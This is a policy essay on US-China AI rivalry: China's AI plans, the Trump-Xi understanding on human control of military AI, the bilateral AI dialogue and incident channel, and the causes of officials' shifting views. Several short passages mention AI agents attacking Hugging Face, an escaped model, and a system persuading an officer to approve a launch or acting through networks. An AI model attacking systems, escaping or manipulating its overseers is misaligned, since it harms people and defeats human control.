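China's official plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the world's future would presumably put less emphasis on these targets.

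Rendall and colleagues add that there is nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so American companies can download and study them. Publishing weights helps the developers win customers but is a poor way to build a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues also note that the American technology industry does much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat. They compare the industry with earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign dangers.

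In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the analyst Paul Triolo says that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. American officials disagree, and one told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was helping China's military and intelligence services. Triolo thinks Beijing knows the American argument about decisive strategic advantage but probably hasn't thought through its implications. If he is right, China's present restraint may not last once Beijing has thought them through.

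China's chip purchases are another clue to whether it is racing to build superintelligence. Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He added that China is "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country racing to superintelligence should want every good chip it can get, while one preparing for a long competition might prefer not to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

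The strongest evidence on the other side comes from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence able to improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is aiming for AGI. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu's speech was partly advertising. At the time, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about five times that annual amount on capital investment in 2025.

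If Alibaba came close to superintelligence, the Chinese government could take over the project and adopt the company's goal as its own. China could therefore enter the race to build it late and without having planned to, and anyone reading its AI Plus policy would have little warning.

A secret state project is also possible, and China's application-centred plans are only weak evidence against one. Suppose, for illustration, that a government racing in secret would publish such plans 60% of the time, and a government that wasn't racing would do so 95% of the time. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance of a secret race at 39% after seeing the plans.

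The evidence suggests that China's government wants to lead in AI as an industry, while some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. It doesn't support the common American assumption that the government has already committed to building superintelligence first.

### Human control of weapons

American and Chinese leaders have agreed most easily on weapons. Officials from the two countries held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

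Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people "should always be involved" in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Xinhua passage it quotes says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention the armed forces.

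In a written declaration from Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Putin said the three broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI that could threaten security.

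| Date | Statement | What it concerns | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | AI in general | Both governments' accounts |
| November 2026 | People are involved in military decisions that AI makes | Military operations | None; Bessent described it |
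| November 2026 | AI stays under human control | AI in general | Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks |

Bessent's wording leaves a lot open. His first sentence covers "any" military decision and his second only "major" actions, so it is unclear whether a small drone strike counts. "Involved" is also a weak term. If a targeting system proposes 400 strikes in an eight-hour shift, an officer who has to approve each one is involved, but with an average of 72 seconds per strike will mostly be trusting the machine.

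Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions people must make. He says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, which will make slow human review unpopular.

Even a precise and binding version would do little to address superintelligence. A rule that an officer must approve each launch restrains commanders who might otherwise leave the decision to a machine, but it doesn't ensure that people can correct or switch off a system working against them. Such a system might persuade the officer to approve a launch, or do damage through computer networks without any launch.

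A government could also follow the rule while racing to build superintelligence. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened controls on chips and on remote access to them three days before Trump and Xi met.

The understanding could still be very useful. One danger of an AI race is that a war starts because a machine misread a radar signal, and both governments can reduce that risk without agreeing about superintelligence.

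### A dialogue with two names

The dialogue that the US and Chinese governments announced in September could cover superintelligence. It began as part of trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led economic talks in New York on 20 September, and that their teams also discussed AI. Xi met Trump at the White House four days later, and the announcement followed.

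The US and Chinese governments use different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two descriptions otherwise mostly match, and both include an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

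The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. A Chinese spokesperson was more careful, saying that China attached importance to the American position and respected its choice of wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. That stops short of adopting the term, but a reader of the American text could easily think that the two powers had opened talks on superintelligence.

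Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. If the second account is right, Xi's calls for control also serve China's interest in catching up. They could still be sincere, since a country that is behind has good reasons to fear both that its rival will win and that its rival will cause an accident.

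The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and he wanted to avoid misunderstandings between them. Shared testing methods would be more relevant to superintelligence than anything in the understanding on weapons, because both countries would benefit if neither released a model it had not tested properly.

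If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American operation, and a quick message through the incident channel could have calmed things down. But a government can't warn anyone about an incident that the company responsible hasn't yet noticed.

A government may also prefer to keep quiet, because reporting an escaped model reveals that it has a powerful system and weak security, which a rival might exploit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

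It is unclear whether the two governments have formally met for the dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had expected their meeting to be that exchange. But press reports of Bessent's interview and Xinhua's account don't mention a separate session where officials compared testing methods or settled how the channel would work. There is reason for caution, because the second round of the 2024 Geneva talks never took place.

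Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules. He described a more modest aim to NBC, saying that it was good to have some limits, "at least on a minimal basis". *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when NBC asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could fairly easily put Bessent's sentence about weapons in writing there, but a limit on superintelligence would require the definitions they have so far left out.

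## Why officials have moved between the two views

Leaders who leave terms undefined can move from one claim to the other without admitting they have changed their minds. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in 2023, and by 2025 she was urging Europe to compete in the AI race. Trump moved slightly the other way in 2026. The common explanations for such shifts are expert warnings, technical shocks, changes of government, company lobbying and public opinion.

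If one of these were the main cause, officials should have switched views soon after it changed. The dates are easy to check but hard to interpret, because the possible causes tended to change at about the same time.

| Period | Possible causes | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to May 2023 | ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement | Company promises, Biden's order, the Bletchley summit |
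| January 2025 | Trump takes office, DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Biden's order revoked, Vance's speech in Paris |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Genesis Mission, with no limit on superintelligence |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter, the attack on Hugging Face | The bill to ban superintelligence, Trump's UN speech, the voluntary accord |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress, Wang's essay, the OpenAI and Anthropic proposals | Sanders's emergency speech |

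Some of these sequences could be coincidences. Suppose that prominent warnings appear at random, four a year on average. The chance that at least one falls in the three months before any given speech or law is 1 − e^−1, or about 63%, even if no official reads them. Officials' stated reasons are better evidence than dates, though politicians don't always give their real reasons.

### Expert warnings

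If expert warnings were the main cause of these shifts, officials should have become more cautious after each one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

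Roussel and colleagues say these warnings "triggered rapid political action". They point to Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. By May 2024, eleven countries and the EU had agreed to link such institutes in a network. The political action did come after the warnings, but Roussel and colleagues give no other evidence that the warnings caused it.

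Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence, because she repeated the extinction statement less than four months after its release. Biden's reasons were more mixed. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that while at Camp David, Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him plenty more to worry about.

Critics of the warnings also think the warnings had an effect. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, calls forecasts of imminent AGI influential, "and not in a good way". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for setting up task forces on frontier AI while protections for workers and limits on algorithmic surveillance remained inadequate.

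But a warning that superintelligence is near can also persuade officials to race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate. Bostrom had developed the third idea in a book mostly about the danger of losing control. Jason Matheny, one of the officials who worked on Biden's chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Expert warnings may therefore have contributed as much to the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI as they did to the Bletchley summit.

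The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories want a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

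The signatories from politics and the military were unusually varied. Fortune (2025) named Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including seven from former members of Congress from both parties. But all of these officials had left office, so they no longer had to defend a policy or vote on a bill.

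James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied that a prohibition would give China "an enormous advantage", and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and the White House showed no new caution.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter signed by employees of the AI companies, asked Washington to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research. Two months later Amodei used almost the same phrase in the title of his essay, which suggests that the letter influenced at least one chief executive. Its effect on officials is much harder to identify, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, and officials may have been responding to the attack.

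### Technical shocks

A surprising advance or accident can be expected to move officials of every party at about the same time. The response to ChatGPT partly fits this pattern, since senators from both parties were questioning Altman about dangerous AI within six months of its release. But Washington was already trying to stay ahead of China before ChatGPT appeared. The Biden administration had imposed broad controls on chip sales to China a month earlier, in October 2022.

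DeepSeek's R1 is a poor explanation for Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order. The Chinese company released the model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right because the order had held American companies back. R1 gave Trump's officials a new argument for a decision they had already made, and it may have had more influence on what they said over the following weeks.

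Officials reacted to the Hugging Face attack in opposite ways, and each side seems to have interpreted it through the view it already held. Sanders and Casar cited the summer's incidents as a reason to ban superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues record that Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in mid-September.

The attack had a clearer effect on companies. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and OpenAI paused some of its training. The companies had to decide what to do with their own models, while politicians could react to the news without changing anything.

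### Changes of government

If elections were the main cause, policy should change when a new government arrives and stay fairly steady in between. January 2025 fits this pattern best, because Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

The rivalry with China continued after the change of president. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Those officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, so they restricted its supply of chips. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, a definition under which selling chips to China can count as progress.

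The election therefore replaced one kind of leadership policy with another. Biden's policy was closer to the full leadership claim, even though his officials talked more about safety. Trump's was closer to treating AI as an ordinary export industry.

Elections explain less of the shift outside the United States. Von der Leyen held the same office when she quoted the extinction statement and when she called for Europe to compete. Britain changed its government in July 2024 but did not rename its AI Safety Institute until February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. The renaming may have had more to do with the American election than the British one.

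Trump's officials have also moved between the two views without an election. Scott Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. By September he was leading economic talks with China in which the two teams also discussed AI.

### Company lobbying

If companies drive policy, one would expect officials to adopt the companies' arguments after hearing them, and the resulting policies to benefit those companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined this in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study of technology companies' role in the "AI race". An article in Transformer by one of the four draws on newspaper advertisements, company papers, congressional testimony and interviews with specialists on China.

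The earliest cited cases of technology executives invoking competition with China date from soon after China published its national AI plan in 2017. That year, Sam Altman reportedly sought billions in public money for OpenAI by telling American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China.

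Defence suppliers used the same argument and won large contracts. Palantir won up to $10 billion in Pentagon work, and Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, won a $249 million deal. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang declared in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War", but twenty-two months later he was warning against a handover to AI.

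In 2025 the White House asked companies what should go into its AI action plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar appeals to competition from Anthropic and Google. The plan, published that July, opened by declaring a race for global dominance.

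Lobbying may not explain this, because Trump had made "global AI dominance" official policy on 23 January, before the companies replied. They may have been repeating the president's language back to him. Heeks and He (2024) also put more weight on governments, arguing in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* that the idea of an AI cold war came largely from state actors and policy commentators who treated AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses.

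Companies also want different things. Anthropic supports tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls them "misguided". Some company will have lobbied for whatever a government decides about chips, so those decisions are a weak test of companies' influence on officials. A better test is what officials do when the most prominent laboratories ask for something the government doesn't want. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman said the industry should pace itself, and Trump still opposed a slowdown. But Zuckerberg saw no need for one, so Trump could still side with part of the industry.

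In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as the firm wanted, but his stated objection was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models instead of on how risky a model's uses were.

Lobbyists can succeed without mentioning an AI race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how Altman used stories about small businesses to connect AI development with American values.

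Like the companies, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, paid for influence. It funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two institutions whose researchers helped shape Biden's policy, and supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Its grants could have pushed officials towards both claims at once.

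### Whether the rivalry is real

In a 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of three dangers: race language could make caution and cooperation harder even if nobody was racing, a real race could lead to corner-cutting or conflict, and the winner could gain too much power. The first danger has some anecdotal support. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a Shanghai conference when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

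In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race with China for lasting dominance a fiction. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is trying to reach that point first. His co-author adds that in its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

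He fears that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) raises the same concern, and Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports its contributors' view that the framing's accuracy matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling. The AI Now Institute says the framing is a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

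A threat can still be real if someone profits from describing it. McBride, in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, argues that China is integrating its own AI throughout its economy and could greatly extend its influence if America doesn't do the same. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, gives a cause that doesn't depend on lobbying. States have trouble telling civilian AI from military AI, so each may see a threat in the other's ordinary progress.

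These replies don't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because they concern a different race. China could be a formidable rival in factories, exports and military software without planning to build superintelligence first. In a Brookings discussion, the panellist Edelman said that some people on both sides do see a race, but that it doesn't drive most American policy. Transformer also accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere.

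### Public opinion

If voters were the main cause, we would expect officials to have changed position after public opinion did. The Future of Life Institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults around the start of October 2025. According to Fortune, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Hardin's press release says instead that scientists must agree it is safe and controllable, which is a lower standard than proof. In the same survey, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development.

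The sponsor campaigns for a prohibition, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated what the last figure shows when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The people who didn't choose the status quo include the undecided and those who want fast development under some rules. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous machine should be safe first when the question mentions no drawbacks.

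Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64% figure. In that poll, from May 2023, 61% said yes to a different question, whether AI threatened humanity's future. In a YouGov poll that April, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 American adults in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that promotes American competitiveness. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. About 80% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These figures imply that at least about 60% of the people surveyed held both views.

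Public opinion was consistent with officials' calls for caution in 2023 and 2026, but not with their turn towards dominance in 2025, when large majorities still wanted safety rules. These surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether Americans became more worried between 2023 and 2025. Politicians may also care less about what voters tell pollsters than about whether an issue changes how people vote.

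Voters who want both safety and a lead over China leave officials a lot of freedom. Chip controls and voluntary testing appeal to these voters on both counts, which may help explain why Washington has preferred them to a pause. None of these polling questions asked people to choose between a safety rule and staying ahead of China.
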